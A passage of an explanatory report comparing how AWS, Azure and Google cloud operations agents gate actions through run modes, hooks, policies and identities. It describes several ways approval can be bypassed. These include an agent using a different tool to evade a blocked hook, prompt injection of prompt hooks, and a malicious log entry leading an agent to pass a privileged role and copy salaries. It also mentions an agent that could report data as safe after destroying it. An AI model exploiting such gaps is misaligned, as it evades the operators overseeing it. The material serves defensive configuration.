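The action role and its session policy govern requests to AWS, so they can't limit what the agent does in GitHub. There, the agent can do only what the customer's GitHub connection allows. Since 22 September, for example, customers who connect GitHub through their own private app have been able to choose either read-only or read and write access. With a read-only app, GitHub rejects code changes even if an engineer has approved them.

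GitHub's rules for the repository matter when the agent has read and write access. If the agent's connection lets it merge changes into a branch that deploys automatically, an approved action in GitHub can change production even in an AWS account that has no action role.

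## How does Azure SRE Agent decide whether to act, ask or refuse?

AWS's agent needs somebody's approval for every write action. Whether Azure SRE Agent needs approval depends on settings that the operator can set in several places. The best-known is the run mode, which is either Review or Autonomous. The service checks the run mode last, so the agent can restart a server without asking even when the operator has chosen Review.

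### Review and Autonomous modes

Microsoft's *Run Modes*, in a copy from 26 October 2026, uses the example of a slow web app to illustrate Review and Autonomous modes. In Review mode, the agent proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and shows Approve and Deny buttons. Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve. In Autonomous mode, the agent restarts the app and then reports that it has done so.

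Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous mode for faults in test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. The Read-only mode of the 2025 preview is no longer listed, although Microsoft still mentioned it in its guide to repairs in June 2026. An operator can get much the same effect by giving the agent's identity only Reader access.

The operator picks a global mode when creating the agent, and the default is Review. Each incident response plan (the operator's instructions for handling one kind of incident) and each scheduled task also has its own mode, which is Autonomous by default. The global mode applies only where no plan or task mode exists. Microsoft gave the same defaults in June 2026, but contradicted itself by writing that operators don't set run modes at the agent level and then describing the setting that lets them do so.

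If an operator accepts every default, an engineer chatting with the agent presumably gets a request for approval before a restart, because the global mode applies. But when an alert triggers a response plan at three in the morning, the agent may restart the same app without asking anyone. The defaults are therefore least restrictive when nobody is watching. In October 2025 Microsoft wrote that by default the agent "never executes write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval", which no longer describes a response plan with default settings.

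The agent's initial Reader access makes this less alarming. When an Autonomous plan reaches a write, the agent requests temporary use of a person's access, which Microsoft says only an administrator can authorise. But once an administrator gives the agent's identity a write role, perhaps because the team wants to approve a few repairs in chat, every plan still on its default setting can make changes unattended. Administrators should check each plan's mode before they grant the role.

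Tightening the agent's global mode may not affect scheduled tasks that already exist. When a Standard User (the role below administrator) creates a scheduled task through Azure's programming interface, the agent service refuses any mode looser than the global one, but it checks this only when the task is created. If an administrator later changes the global mode from Autonomous to Review, existing Autonomous tasks keep running in Autonomous mode.

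### Four controls, in order

Each time the model tries to use a tool, such as the one that runs Azure commands, the agent service works through up to four controls. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, in a copy from June 2026, gives this order:

1. Hooks, which are the operator's own checks. A hook can allow the call, deny it, ask a person or return no opinion.
2. Tool access policies, which allow, deny or ask about a call by matching the tool's name and sometimes its arguments.
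3. Default approval. Some tools require approval as standard, and an operator can set a connector (a link to an outside service) to "Ask".
4. The run mode. Review pauses for a person, and Autonomous approves the call automatically.

If a hook allows a call, denies it or asks a person, the service skips the three controls below. A policy that allows or denies the call is also final. The run mode applies only when a policy or the default approval has marked the call as needing approval, and it determines whether a person or the software gives that approval. If nothing has marked the call, it runs in either mode.

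The service checks policy rules in a fixed order, with deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so a call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule runs. The rules are text patterns in which an asterisk stands for any text. Microsoft's sample policy allows all Azure read commands, asks before "kubectl apply" (which changes a Kubernetes cluster) and denies Azure delete commands.

An operator can set policies at three scopes:

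| Scope | What it covers | Who sets the rules | Rules available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Every conversation and every custom agent | Administrators | Allow, ask, deny |
| Custom agent | One specialised agent that the operator has built | Administrators or the custom agent's author | Allow |
| Conversation | One conversation | Any user | Allow |

Rules at the two narrower scopes can only remove approval requirements, not add them. They can override a global ask rule but not a global deny rule. A team that wants its database agent to ask more often than its other agents therefore has to use a hook on that agent instead of a rule.

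### Five calls traced through the controls

The five calls below all concern one web app, and the operator has configured no hooks.

| Call | Matching policy | Approval needed by default? | Run mode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the app's settings | None | No | Either | Runs |
| Restart the app | None | Yes | Review | Waits for an administrator |
| Restart the app, with an allow rule for restarts | Allow | Not checked | Not checked | Runs at once |
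| Restart the app, with an ask rule for restarts | Ask | Not checked | Autonomous | Runs, with automatic approval |
| Delete the app, with a global deny rule | Deny | Not checked | Not checked | Blocked |

The read runs because nothing marks it as needing approval. The plain restart uses the agent's tool for Azure write commands, which needs approval, so the run mode applies and an administrator sees the approval buttons.

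An allow rule makes restarts a pre-authorised class of action. This is a much smaller step than switching to Autonomous mode, because the agent still has to ask before it resizes the app or changes its settings. An operator can narrow the class further by including more of the command in the pattern, such as the name of one test app.

Patterns match text, so a rule can miss a command if the model writes its options in a different order. When an allow rule misses a command, the agent asks for approval and the operator loses a few seconds, but when a deny rule misses one, the call goes on to the later controls and may run. Writing allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly therefore makes sense.

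The ask rule is the one most likely to mislead, because it only marks a call as needing approval, and in Autonomous mode the software supplies that approval. An operator who writes "ask before restarts" would expect the agent to ask a person. Response plans are Autonomous by default, so an operator could add an ask rule for every dangerous command and never be asked about one during an incident. To get a pause in Autonomous mode, the operator needs a hook that returns "ask", which makes the service wait for a person in any run mode.

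The deny rule applies in both modes and overrides allow rules at any scope. For Azure resources, it mostly duplicates the product's own block on delete commands, which returns an error and directs the user to the Azure portal. It may matter more for Kubernetes. Microsoft's sample policy denies "kubectl delete" separately, which suggests that the built-in block may not cover it.

A deny rule can also fail to block the same action when it is done through a different tool. Microsoft's shorthand "bash" lets an operator write one rule for all the tools that take typed commands, including the Azure and Kubernetes ones, but it doesn't cover the Python tool. A rule that denies every typed Azure delete command would not match a Python script that deletes an app, so the operator needs a separate rule for the Python tool.

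### Who can remove an approval

According to the documentation, any user can add an allow rule for one conversation, but only an administrator can press Approve. Taken literally, this means a junior engineer who isn't allowed to approve a restart could write a rule that makes approval unnecessary.

Microsoft suggests using conversation rules to give an on-call engineer "a temporary override", or to stop the agent asking again about a tool the user has already checked. Both uses are reasonable, but it seems odd to let any user add these rules when, according to Microsoft's *user roles*, only administrators can change the agent's settings or its response plans. The service may apply a further restriction that Microsoft has not documented. An operator can check this by signing in to a test environment as a Standard User, adding an allow rule and asking for a restart.

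If the rule works as documented, a global ask rule offers no protection, because an allow rule overrides it. A global deny rule would work, but it would also stop the agent from restarting anything, even with an administrator's approval. A hook that returns "ask" comes before all the policies, so it looks like the natural solution.

Hooks have a similar weakness. Microsoft's *Create and Manage Hooks via Portal*, in a copy from 9 November 2026, describes a menu in each conversation where people can switch hooks on and off, including those whose activation is set to "Always". Only Microsoft's own required hooks are locked. The tutorial doesn't mention limiting the menu to administrators, so an operator who relies on a hook should also test whether other users can switch it off.

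None of these routes gives the agent a permission that its identity lacks, so withholding write access remains the firmer limit.

### How a hook can override a deny rule

A hook can be a short script, which Microsoft calls a command hook, or a prompt that a second language model answers. Hooks can run at four points: when a conversation starts, before a tool call, after a tool call, and when the agent is about to give its final response. Only a hook that runs before a tool call can prevent that call.

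A command hook can also let through a call that a global deny rule would otherwise block. This is useful for exceptions that are hard to define with a text pattern. For example, an administrator might deny all Kubernetes deletions, then write a hook that checks the full command and permits deletions in one test cluster. The service logs every such override.

A script can remove safeguards by accident because of how it reports its decision. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, also in a copy from 9 November, the service goes on to check the policies if a script returns only "ok: true". If the script adds a permission decision of "allow", the service skips both the policies and the default approval. The two answers are easy to confuse. An administrator might write a hook that looks for three dangerous commands and returns "allow" for everything else. That hook would cancel every global deny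 rule for the tools it covers, leaving the operator with fewer safeguards than before.

Who can write hooks therefore matters, but Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. The reference restricts this to SRE Agent Administrators, while the tutorial requires "Contributor role or higher" on the agent. Contributor is a general Azure role that many engineers hold for other reasons. Until Microsoft reconciles the two, an operator should assume that anyone with Contributor or higher on the agent can write hooks.

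Hooks can fail in less obvious ways as well:

- If a script crashes, the default is to let the call continue to the other controls. Microsoft recommends changing this setting to "block" for any hook that matters to security.
- Prompt hooks can't return "ask". If the second model answers that way, the service treats the answer as no objection, and the call can run without a pause from the hook.
- An "ask" from one hook ends the sequence, so later hooks never run. If an early hook asks about all writes and a later one denies writes to the payment database, an administrator can approve a write that the later hook would have refused.
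- The agent can hand part of its work to a child agent, which does not inherit hooks that the operator attached to the main agent. A child agent also can't stop to ask a person, so an "ask" before a tool call blocks the call.

Microsoft warns against treating a prompt hook as a security boundary. The second model reads the command and its arguments as text, which leaves it open to prompt injection. A script with fixed rules avoids this but can still miss a dangerous command written in an unfamiliar way. Microsoft advises using these hooks to catch honest mistakes, and relying on policies and run modes for limits that must hold.

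Operators who set up hooks early in 2026 should check when their hooks run. *Agent Hooks* (Suri, 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, described only two kinds, one that runs after a tool call and one that runs before the final response. The post's safety hook searched commands for phrases such as "DROP TABLE", which destroys a database table. Although this hook ran after the tool call, Suri wrote that it would block unapproved operations immediately.

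But a hook that runs after a command cannot prevent it. Microsoft's November tutorial now demonstrates this with a command that deletes a folder. The command runs, and the agent receives the block message instead of the command's output. With the March hook, the agent could destroy a table, read that the operation was "BLOCKED", and might well tell the engineer that the data was safe. Anyone who copied the March hook should move the check to before the tool call.

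### Actions that have no Approve button

In Review mode, the buttons cover Azure infrastructure operations, including Azure and Kubernetes commands, but not e-mails, posts to Microsoft Teams or queries to outside data sources. The agent takes those actions based on its own reasoning and the instructions in its response plan.

Microsoft probably left these actions out because a team would soon tire of approving every progress message. But some of them are harder to undo than a restart. A wrongly restarted app usually comes back within a minute, but nobody can undo e-mailing a log extract with customers' names to the wrong address. An operator who picks Review for caution still has an agent that can send messages unattended.

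The operator can close this gap with an ask rule for the e-mail tool if the agent is in Review mode. In Autonomous mode that rule has no effect, so the operator needs a hook or a deny rule.

Sorting calls by tool also means that some harmless reads need approval. Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog includes a design for a cost report that has to send its query as an HTTP POST request, a type of web request that programs often use to submit changes. The design therefore uses the agent's tool for write commands, even though the query only reads data. A team that wants the report every Monday without an approval click might allow that whole tool, which would also pre-authorise restarts and configuration changes. An allow rule that matches only the query's text would avoid this.

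### What changed at Ignite 2026

Microsoft extended Azure SRE Agent to other clouds at its Ignite conference, where the main announcements came on 17 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Co-Pilot Workspaces To Agent 365 Business Analytics* (2026). It now has built-in connectors for AWS and Google Cloud, both in public preview. Microsoft states that the agent's existing run modes and tool approval policies also apply to these connectors.

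A Google Cloud connection in Azure SRE Agent starts with read access, and switching it to write adds no permissions in Google Cloud itself. For AWS, the operator manages tools and approvals on one page, and all AWS connections share those settings. A company therefore can't use that page to allow a tool in its test account but require approval for it in its production account. It has to set any difference between the accounts through the AWS role behind each connection.

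It isn't entirely clear how Review mode handles writes to AWS or Google Cloud. The October documentation limits the Approve and Deny buttons to Azure infrastructure operations, but the November announcement doesn't mention that limit. An operator who connects another cloud should explicitly set that cloud's write tools to ask, and confirm in a test account that the agent pauses.

Microsoft also previewed a much more restricted version of the agent for Azure Container Apps, a service for running software in containers. An engineer opens a temporary session from an app's page and asks a question. The agent uses the engineer's own identity, requests approval before it reads anything, and can only propose repairs. The main product doesn't require approval for reads by default. Requiring it here is practical because the engineer who opened the session is there to respond.

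### The boundary that Microsoft's engineers described

In August 2026, Microsoft engineers published an account of how they had rebuilt Azure SRE Agent after a year in production. Under the "current production boundary" they described, the agent reads without approval, waits for a person's approval before every write, and cannot delete anything.

This boundary is stricter than the default settings, and the engineers don't say whose production systems they mean. They were most likely describing how Microsoft runs the agent on its own systems. Although much of their account concerns the product's design, the boundary can't apply to every customer, because Microsoft documented an Autonomous mode in both June and October, each time as the default for response plans. The boundary matches Review mode combined with the product's own block on deletions.

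A customer who wants the same boundary has to build it by setting every response plan and scheduled task to Review, removing allow rules that cover writes, and checking that no hook returns "allow" for a write. The customer would also need to keep people from adding their own allow rules in conversations, which may not be possible with policies alone.

Even a careful setup depends on Microsoft having covered every way the agent can make a change. The engineers report that they recently closed a gap that let the agent bypass the hooks by using a different tool to perform an action that had been blocked in the first. Customers can't easily check for similar gaps, which is another reason not to give the agent's identity delete permissions.

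The engineers don't think their boundary should be permanent. They argue that if every write needs a click, a person is still operating the system, just through a new interface. The boundary also treats all writes alike, although shutting down a spare test machine is much less risky than shutting down one that a payment service depends on.

The engineers are therefore building a guard that scores each proposed action separately from the agent's reasoning. The score depends on the operation, the target, and whether the evidence for the action is current and corroborated. Low-risk actions with good evidence go ahead, while actions on critical targets or with weak evidence wait for a person. The engineers call this the least settled part of their design. They also write that it already lets the agent respond to an incident and take low-risk actions by itself, which seems to conflict with a rule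 that every write waits. This may be because they are testing the guard in a few places.

Customers' own settings are worst at checking the evidence behind an action. A tool access policy can match the operation and, if the command names it, the target, but it cannot check whether the agent's diagnosis rests on a measurement from a minute ago or on a monitoring system that has stopped responding. A hook could partly check this, since it receives the full command and can read a transcript of the investigation. An operator could write a hook that refuses a restart unless the transcript contains a recent failed health check, but would have to build and maintain such a rule for each kind of repair.

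## Whose authority does an approved action use?

Teams usually share one cloud operations agent, and it often has wider access than some of the people who use it. Suppose a junior engineer can view the payment service's settings but doesn't have permission to restart it, and asks the agent to do so. If the agent has that permission and the cloud provider checks only the agent's identity, the service restarts, even though the provider would have refused the same command from the engineer.

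Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of other people, and it is "confused" when it does so for somebody who had no right to the result. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write to a billing file. When a user told the compiler to save output under that file's name, it overwrote the billing records.

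An approval gate doesn't necessarily help, because the payment service still restarts if the junior engineer can also press Approve. The problem extends to reading data, since an engineer who can't open customer logs might ask the agent to summarise them. Prompt injection is an extreme case, in which the person behind the request may have no access to the company's systems.

### Google: the user's own permissions in chat

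According to Google Cloud, Gemini Cloud Assist works under the identity of whoever is using the chat panel and can't see or modify anything that person couldn't. The junior engineer's restart would therefore fail. A user needs one role to chat with the assistant and separate permissions on the resources a task involves, according to Google Cloud's *IAM requirements for using Gemini Cloud Assist*.

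Google also requires the user's "explicit consent" to every change. The same person asks and consents, so no second person reviews the request. This consent protects mainly against the model misunderstanding the user, and does little to stop a senior engineer from making a bad decision.

This design is weaker for users with a lot of access. If a malicious log entry leads the model to propose a harmful command to an administrator, Google Cloud's permission check will probably let it through, because the administrator is allowed to run it. Consent is then the last safeguard, and an outsider who gets past it has used the administrator's authority.

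### Google: a separate identity in the background

A background investigation has no user whose permissions it could use, so Google gives the agent its own identity in each project. Background agents are off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Configure administrator settings*. Once an administrator turns them on, the identity can by default read only telemetry and logs. It can't read data in databases or storage buckets unless the administrator grants that access.

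The administrator still has to give the identity its roles. For troubleshooting, Google Cloud's *Set up Proactive Mode* suggests Support User and Service Usage Consumer. But Google's general guidance on roles offers a table of job roles as a starting point for "users or agent identities", and some of those roles are for deploying and updating infrastructure. An administrator who picked one of them for the background agent would give it permission to make changes, and the only remaining barrier would be Google's promise that background investigations don't change anything.

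The separate identity also brings back a mild form of the confused deputy problem. Anyone with the Gemini Cloud Assist Viewer role can view the results of background investigations, so a person could read a finding based on logs they have no permission to open.

### What Google's Agent Actions can change

Agent Actions is Google's name for the feature that lets Gemini Cloud Assist make changes. Google Cloud's *Integrate Gemini Cloud Assist with third-party tools using MCP* explains how to connect Gemini Cloud Assist to outside AI applications, such as ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool called invoke_operation can create, update and delete resources, but only when Agent Actions are enabled. Google describes this tool as the only way for the assistant to make changes.

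The tool's own specification in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* is much narrower. It lists only two operations, both for Kubernetes. "Apply" creates or updates a resource from a written description, and "patch" changes part of an existing one, such as the number of copies of an app that should run. Neither is a delete operation. But "apply" has an option to override another program's control of a setting. With it, the agent could overwrite the number of copies set by an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes copies as demand changes.

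Google also describes a second tool that seems able to make changes. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*, the general-purpose tool ask_cloud_assist can restart a virtual machine or update a firewall rule, and it "verifies user consent" before it runs the command. Neither example is one of the two Kubernetes operations. The general tool may pass such requests to invoke_operation internally, with more operations available, or one of the descriptions may be out of date. Until Google clarifies this, operators should assume that both tools can make changes.

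To use these tools, a person needs permission to call MCP tools, a Gemini Cloud Assist role of User or higher, and the usual permissions on the resource. Google Cloud announced MCP access in April 2026 as a private preview that customers had to request. It is less clear who can turn on Agent Actions, because Google's list of administrator settings doesn't include the feature and its release notes up to 4 August 2026 don't announce it. Google may be enabling it for selected preview customers.

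Google is also vague about how a user gives consent. On its product page, Google Cloud writes that Gemini Cloud Assist "only acts with explicit user authorization", but a call to invoke_operation has no field for recording consent, only fields for the project, the request and an optional conversation identifier. The user may give consent earlier in the conversation, or Google may expect the outside application to ask for it, since Google labels the tool as destructive and an application can use that label to decide when to pause. In that case, a user who has told the application to stop asking may have removed the approval step without realising it.

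Consent can be much more obvious in the console's chat panel. Google Cloud says that when a user asks for help creating a resource, the assistant replies with code for the user to copy and run.

Outside applications complicate Google's use of the user's own permissions. Google Cloud's *Use the Gemini Cloud Assist remote MCP server* recommends creating a separate identity for any agent that uses the server's tools, so that operators can control and monitor its access. This is sensible, but Gemini Cloud Assist then inherits the agent's permissions rather than those of the person using it. If a whole team shares the agent, a junior engineer can again request a restart that their own permissions wouldn't allow. An operator can reduce this risk with a deny policy that blocks the agent's identity from every tool not marked read-only.

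### Azure: only administrators can approve

Azure SRE Agent normally uses its own identity whoever is asking, so Microsoft instead restricts who can tell it what to do. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* lists four roles:

| Role | Can do | Can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | View conversations and incidents | Chat or request actions |
| Standard User | Chat, request actions, manage scheduled tasks | Approve actions |
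| Author | Build custom agents and response plans | Chat or approve actions |
| Administrator | Approve actions and change the agent's settings | No listed restriction |

In an example from Microsoft, a first-line engineer with the Standard User role asks why an app can't connect to other services. The agent investigates using its own access and finds an invalid storage setting. The engineer then asks for a fix, and the agent drafts a plan to correct the setting and restart the app. The engineer's role doesn't allow them to approve the plan, so it goes to an administrator. Once the administrator approves it, the agent makes the change under its own identity.

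In this example, the repair succeeds because the administrator is allowed to approve it and the agent's identity is allowed to change the app. The administrator doesn't need their own access to the app. An operator who makes a manager an Administrator therefore gives that manager control over everything the agent can change, including systems the manager couldn't change directly.

This protection works only when the agent pauses for approval, and Autonomous mode or an allow rule can prevent that pause. Reads don't normally cause a pause, so a Standard User may be able to use the agent to see logs that Azure would otherwise withhold.

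Microsoft now lets users with the Author role write response plans. An earlier version of its role list had no such role and let only administrators edit these plans. Because the plans are Autonomous by default, an Author who can't approve a restart may be able to write a plan that restarts an app without approval. Microsoft doesn't describe a rule against this, so an operator should give the Author role only to people they would trust with the agent's own permissions.

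Operators should also check who has general Azure rights over the agent. If someone has the Owner or Contributor role on it but no SRE Agent role, the portal offers to make them an Administrator. Contributors normally can't assign roles in Azure, so the offer may work only for Owners.

### Borrowing an administrator's access

Sometimes an administrator wants the agent to make a change that its identity has no permission to make. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes what happens when an agent with read-only access tries to resize an app. Azure refuses the command, and the agent shows a "Grant permissions" button instead of the usual "Approve action". If an administrator clicks it, the agent reruns the command with the administrator's credentials.

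The mechanism is the on-behalf-of flow in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. As Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* explains in general terms, a person signs in to an application and receives an access token, a temporary credential that proves who they are. The application passes this token on, and Entra exchanges it for one that lets the agent act for that person. The agent can't sign in interactively, so a person has to start the process. For Azure SRE Agent, that person must be an administrator with a work or school account.

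The agent borrows the access of the administrator who approves the action, even if a junior engineer asked for the change. Google's chat instead uses the permissions of the person asking. An administrator should therefore find out who wants the change and why before approving it.

One click can also cover more than one operation. Microsoft stores the encrypted token with the approval record and doesn't reuse it for other tasks or sessions. But in a "deep investigation", the agent reuses the token for every operation. Microsoft doesn't say whether each later change gets its own approval request. If later changes don't, the administrator may be authorising changes that the agent has not yet proposed.

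An agent set up with read-only access can still make some changes under its own identity. Microsoft always gives it the Monitoring Contributor role across the whole subscription (an Azure billing and management unit), which lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings. An agent that misdiagnoses a fault could therefore close an alert that engineers still need.

### What happens at three in the morning

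Suppose an alert starts an Autonomous response plan at night, and the agent's identity has only the standard read-only setup. The agent diagnoses the fault and tries to restart the app, but Azure blocks the restart. The agent then asks for an administrator's authorisation, as Microsoft's documentation describes, but the app stays broken because no administrator is there to grant it.

An administrator can't solve this by granting access before going to bed, because the agent doesn't reuse the token in later tasks. Entra supports refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access without another sign-in, so this limit is probably Microsoft's choice rather than a technical necessity. It seems a good choice, because a reusable token could leave an unattended agent with an administrator's access all night.

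An operator who wants repairs to happen at night has to give the agent's identity permanent write access. Microsoft's "Privileged" level does this by adding a contributor role for each type of resource it finds, which is probably more access than any one kind of repair needs. Microsoft notes that operators can't remove individual permissions from the agent and can only remove its access to whole groups of resources. It is therefore better to start with read-only access and add a narrow role, such as permission to restart one app.

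Google's background agent would investigate the same alert and have a diagnosis ready by morning, but it wouldn't attempt a repair. AWS's agent can also investigate, but it wouldn't change anything until somebody asked it to and approved the action.

### How AWS compares

AWS uses a dedicated action role that belongs to neither the requester nor the approver. Its conditions for a change don't include the approver's own permissions on the resource, so an engineer who can't add a network route directly could approve one through the agent if the operator has given them permission to approve.

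AWS's arrangement is close to Azure's, and the choice of approvers matters just as much. However, AWS uses a session policy to limit the role to the approved operation, while Azure's agent can reuse an administrator's token throughout a deep investigation.

| Design | Who can approve? | Whose permissions apply? | Whose name is in the record? | What if nobody is present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, chat | The user who asked | The user's | The user's | Nothing starts |
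| Google, background | Approval doesn't arise | The agent's | The agent's | It investigates but changes nothing |
| Azure, Review mode, agent has write access | An administrator | The agent's | The agent's and the approver's | The change waits |
| Azure, borrowed access | An administrator | The administrator's | The administrator's | The change waits |
| Azure, Autonomous mode, agent has write access | Nobody has to | The agent's | The agent's | The agent makes the change |
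| AWS | Anyone with permission to approve | The action role's, narrowed by the session policy | The approver's | The change waits |

### Who asked for the change?

Google records a change made through chat under the user's name, "as if you took the action". This is partly fair, because the user consented to the change. But if the log entry looks the same as one for a command the user typed, an investigator can't tell from it whether the model wrote the command. Google labels background results "System generated" in its console, but that doesn't help identify changes made through chat.

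Google also leaves an action out of the audit log if the customer hasn't enabled that type of record. Google Cloud always records configuration changes but leaves most records of data access off by default, so the missing actions are mainly reads. An operator who wants to know which customer data the agent has read should turn those records on before enabling the agent.

AWS attributes each approved action to the operator who approved it. Azure's audit view shows what the agent did, who approved it and which identity it used. This is more informative than a single name, particularly when an administrator has lent the agent access. Neither description mentions the person who first asked for the change, whom an investigator most needs to identify in a confused deputy case.

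The conversation should show who asked for an action, but it may be deleted. Azure administrators can delete conversations, so an administrator who approved a bad repair can also delete the request that led to it. In Google's chat panel, only the user who started a conversation can view it. That user can delete it at any time, and Google deletes it automatically after 180 days. A team that may need to explain a change a year later should copy the request into the incident ticket before anyone approves it.

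## Which actions run freely, which wait and which are refused?

All three providers treat some actions more strictly than others, but they differ on which ones. An action is riskier if it is hard to undo, affects many systems or customers, exposes data, or can expand the agent's own powers. The same action can be low-risk by one of these measures and high-risk by another. For example, an engineer can close a wrongly opened port in seconds but can't take back any data an intruder has already copied through it.

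The table shows how each agent treats nine classes of action before the operator adds any rules. All dates are in 2026. If an entry is marked "not established", the agent may still be able to perform the action, so an operator should try it in a test account before relying on the agent to refuse it.

| Action class | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent | Gemini Cloud Assist (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
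| Ordinary reads | Run freely (August) | Run freely in both run modes (June) | Run with the user's permissions in chat; background agents can read telemetry and logs |
| Reads that cost money or expose data | Need an added permission, then run freely (August) | Refused for the store of passwords and keys (January); queries to outside data sources run freely (June) | Background agents need an administrator's grant for databases and storage; costly queries not established |
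| Restarts and scaling | Wait for approval, if AWS supports the operation (August) | Wait in Review mode, run in Autonomous mode (October) | Wait for the user's consent |
| Network and configuration changes | Wait for approval, if AWS supports the operation (August) | Wait in Review mode, run in Autonomous mode (October) | Wait for the user's consent |
| Deletions | Refused (August) | Refused for Azure resources (August); Kubernetes not established | Google's documentation conflicts |
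| Permission changes | Refused for permissions boundaries; the ready-made policy withholds most others (August) | Not established | Not established |
| Handing a role to another service | Refused (August) | Not established | Not established |
| Messages and tickets | Notifications run freely (September); requested changes to tickets wait for approval (November) | E-mails and Teams posts run freely in both modes (June) | Not established |
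| Code changes | Wait for approval and need write access to the repository (November) | No approval button documented (June) | Not established |

The Azure entries apply when no hook or tool access policy has determined the outcome before the service checks the run mode, and when the agent's identity has the necessary permission. Microsoft states that if the identity lacks that permission, the agent asks for temporary access, even for a read and even in Autonomous mode.

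### Reads that cost money or expose data

Ordinary reads run freely because, according to Microsoft's engineers, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident, more than anyone could approve. Most of these calls fetch metrics, logs or settings and carry little risk.

AWS customers can let the agent read much more than this. Classmethod found that optional read permissions covered eight services by the end of July 2026, up from five in June. They let the agent read data including records in DynamoDB databases, files in storage buckets and correspondence with AWS's support staff. On 5 August AWS extended the options to everything in its general ReadOnlyAccess policy, plus permission to run Athena queries and decrypt data.

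The operator adds the chosen permissions to the agent's role once. The agent can then use them in later investigations without asking, including those that start at night. Optional reads are therefore pre-authorised, even though an operator may think of them as just a permission setting.

Some of these reads cost money, because Athena normally charges by the amount of data it scans. In Classmethod's test, a request to count the events in an audit log made Athena scan about 6.25 GB, which took 68.5 seconds. That is a small query, but a company with years of logs could have thousands of times as much data, and the agent chooses what to search. AWS announced in June that when an ordinary log query times out, the agent switches to Athena for stored logs larger than 1 GB. A simple question from an engineer could therefore set off an expensive search.

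AWS offers an "Investigation Cost Guardrail" that estimates the cost before the first billable query and lets the operator decide whether to go ahead. The guardrail is a skill, a set of written instructions for the agent, so it works only if the model follows them. Athena's own limit on how much data a query may scan is a firmer control.

A read can also disturb a live system. One of the optional DynamoDB permissions allows a scan, which reads every record in a table. If the table has a fixed capacity, the scan uses some of that capacity and can slow customers' requests.

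Exposure is the bigger problem, partly because a combination of permissions can reveal data that each permission alone would not. Many teams store database passwords as encrypted parameters in AWS Systems Manager. An agent that can read parameters but not decrypt them sees only encrypted text. If the operator later gives the agent permission to decrypt, perhaps to let it open encrypted log files, it may be able to read the passwords too.

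An agent can then spread the sensitive data it reads. AWS warned in June that its agent doesn't filter personal data out of its summaries, so a customer's address could end up in a chat channel. Microsoft's engineers say their agent once came across a customer's credential in a code repository. The agent repeated the credential in its report on the incident and also kept a copy in its memory, next to a warning against using it. Changing the credential would fix this, but someone first has to notice the copies. The engineers are testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model sees them.

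AWS enforces its limits on optional reads. For the July test, Takayama gave the agent's role AdministratorAccess, which allows practically everything in an account, and AWS still refused to let the agent save the query's results. But the list of allowed reads is now so long that it excludes few, so the operator's choices matter more. Granting access to one named table or bucket is much safer than granting it to all of them.

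### Restarts, scaling and configuration changes

Restarting an application is usually among the safer write actions, because the downtime is brief. It still interrupts requests in progress and clears the application's memory, which may hold the best evidence of what went wrong. Adding capacity costs money but rarely breaks anything, while removing it can overload the remaining servers.

Network and configuration changes often affect more services, because many may depend on the same route or setting. They can also go wrong without anyone noticing. If the agent makes a firewall rule too wide, everything still works and the checks after the repair will pass, whereas a rule that is too narrow makes connections fail and sets off an alarm.

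That risk may explain why AWS's agent couldn't add an inbound firewall rule in August, while Google's assistant can update one with the user's consent.

### What AWS refuses even after approval

AWS's agent refuses three kinds of operation regardless of what the action role allows or who approves. According to Takayama's account of the AWS user guide, the agent explains why it refused and, where possible, describes how to do the operation manually.

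One action the agent can't take is deleting resources, such as servers, storage buckets, database tables, functions and stacks. AWS's reason is that operators should delete these themselves, with their own credentials. An engineer who can approve the agent's actions but lacks permission to delete a database therefore can't get the agent to delete it for them.

The refusal applies equally to a spare test server and the only copy of a database, although losing the server would hardly matter. It would probably also cover the repair in AWS's 2025 demonstration, where the agent recommended terminating a server with a damaged cache.

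AWS also blocks the agent from four operations that set or remove permissions boundaries, because these boundaries restrict the agent and it shouldn't be able to change them. An administrator uses a permissions boundary to cap what an identity can do. The identity can then take only the actions that both its policies and the boundary allow.

The agent refuses any operation that passes a role to another service because, according to AWS, a passed role could indirectly widen what the agent can do.

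Suppose a company keeps salaries in a database that the agent's action role can't read, but another role in the account, payroll-reader, can. A malicious log entry leads the agent to propose a new Lambda function (a small program that AWS runs on demand) with payroll-reader as its role. The engineer on call approves it because it looks like a diagnostic tool. When the function runs, AWS gives it payroll-reader's permissions, so the agent's code can copy the salaries.

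AWS normally requires anyone who hands a role to a service to have a permission called iam:PassRole. It bars the agent from all actions that hand over a role. Many production servers run with a role attached, and the agent can't launch replacements for them.

It also leaves a possible gap when a function already uses payroll-reader. Changing that function's code doesn't involve passing a role, but the new code would run with the same access to salaries. Whether the agent could do this depends on AWS's supported list and the operator's action role. An operator with sensitive functions should leave permission to change their code out of the action role.

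AWS's ready-made action policy backs up two of the three refusals by withholding permission to pass roles or change boundaries, but it allows deletions. An operator who relies on that policy has only AWS's refusal to prevent deletions, unless AWS has also left them off its supported list. Adding a rule to the role that denies deletions would provide a second barrier.

Other permission changes are less clear. The ready-made action policy doesn't grant permission to attach a new policy to a role, for instance, but some AWS services also have their own access rules. It does allow changes to a storage bucket's policy, which can open the bucket's files to the public, and AWS doesn't mention bucket policies in its three refusals.

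The other clouds have their own versions of role passing. In Kubernetes, the description of a new workload can name the account it will run under. Google's "apply" tool creates resources from such descriptions, so a user who consents to a new workload may also be consenting to that account's access. They should check which account the description names.

### Messages, tickets and code changes

Messages don't change servers, and the providers mostly let agents send them without approval. The main risk is that a message exposes information to the wrong people. In October AWS let its agent post investigation cards to Microsoft Teams, including channels that a company can share with other organisations, so a finding meant for the operations team could reach a supplier.

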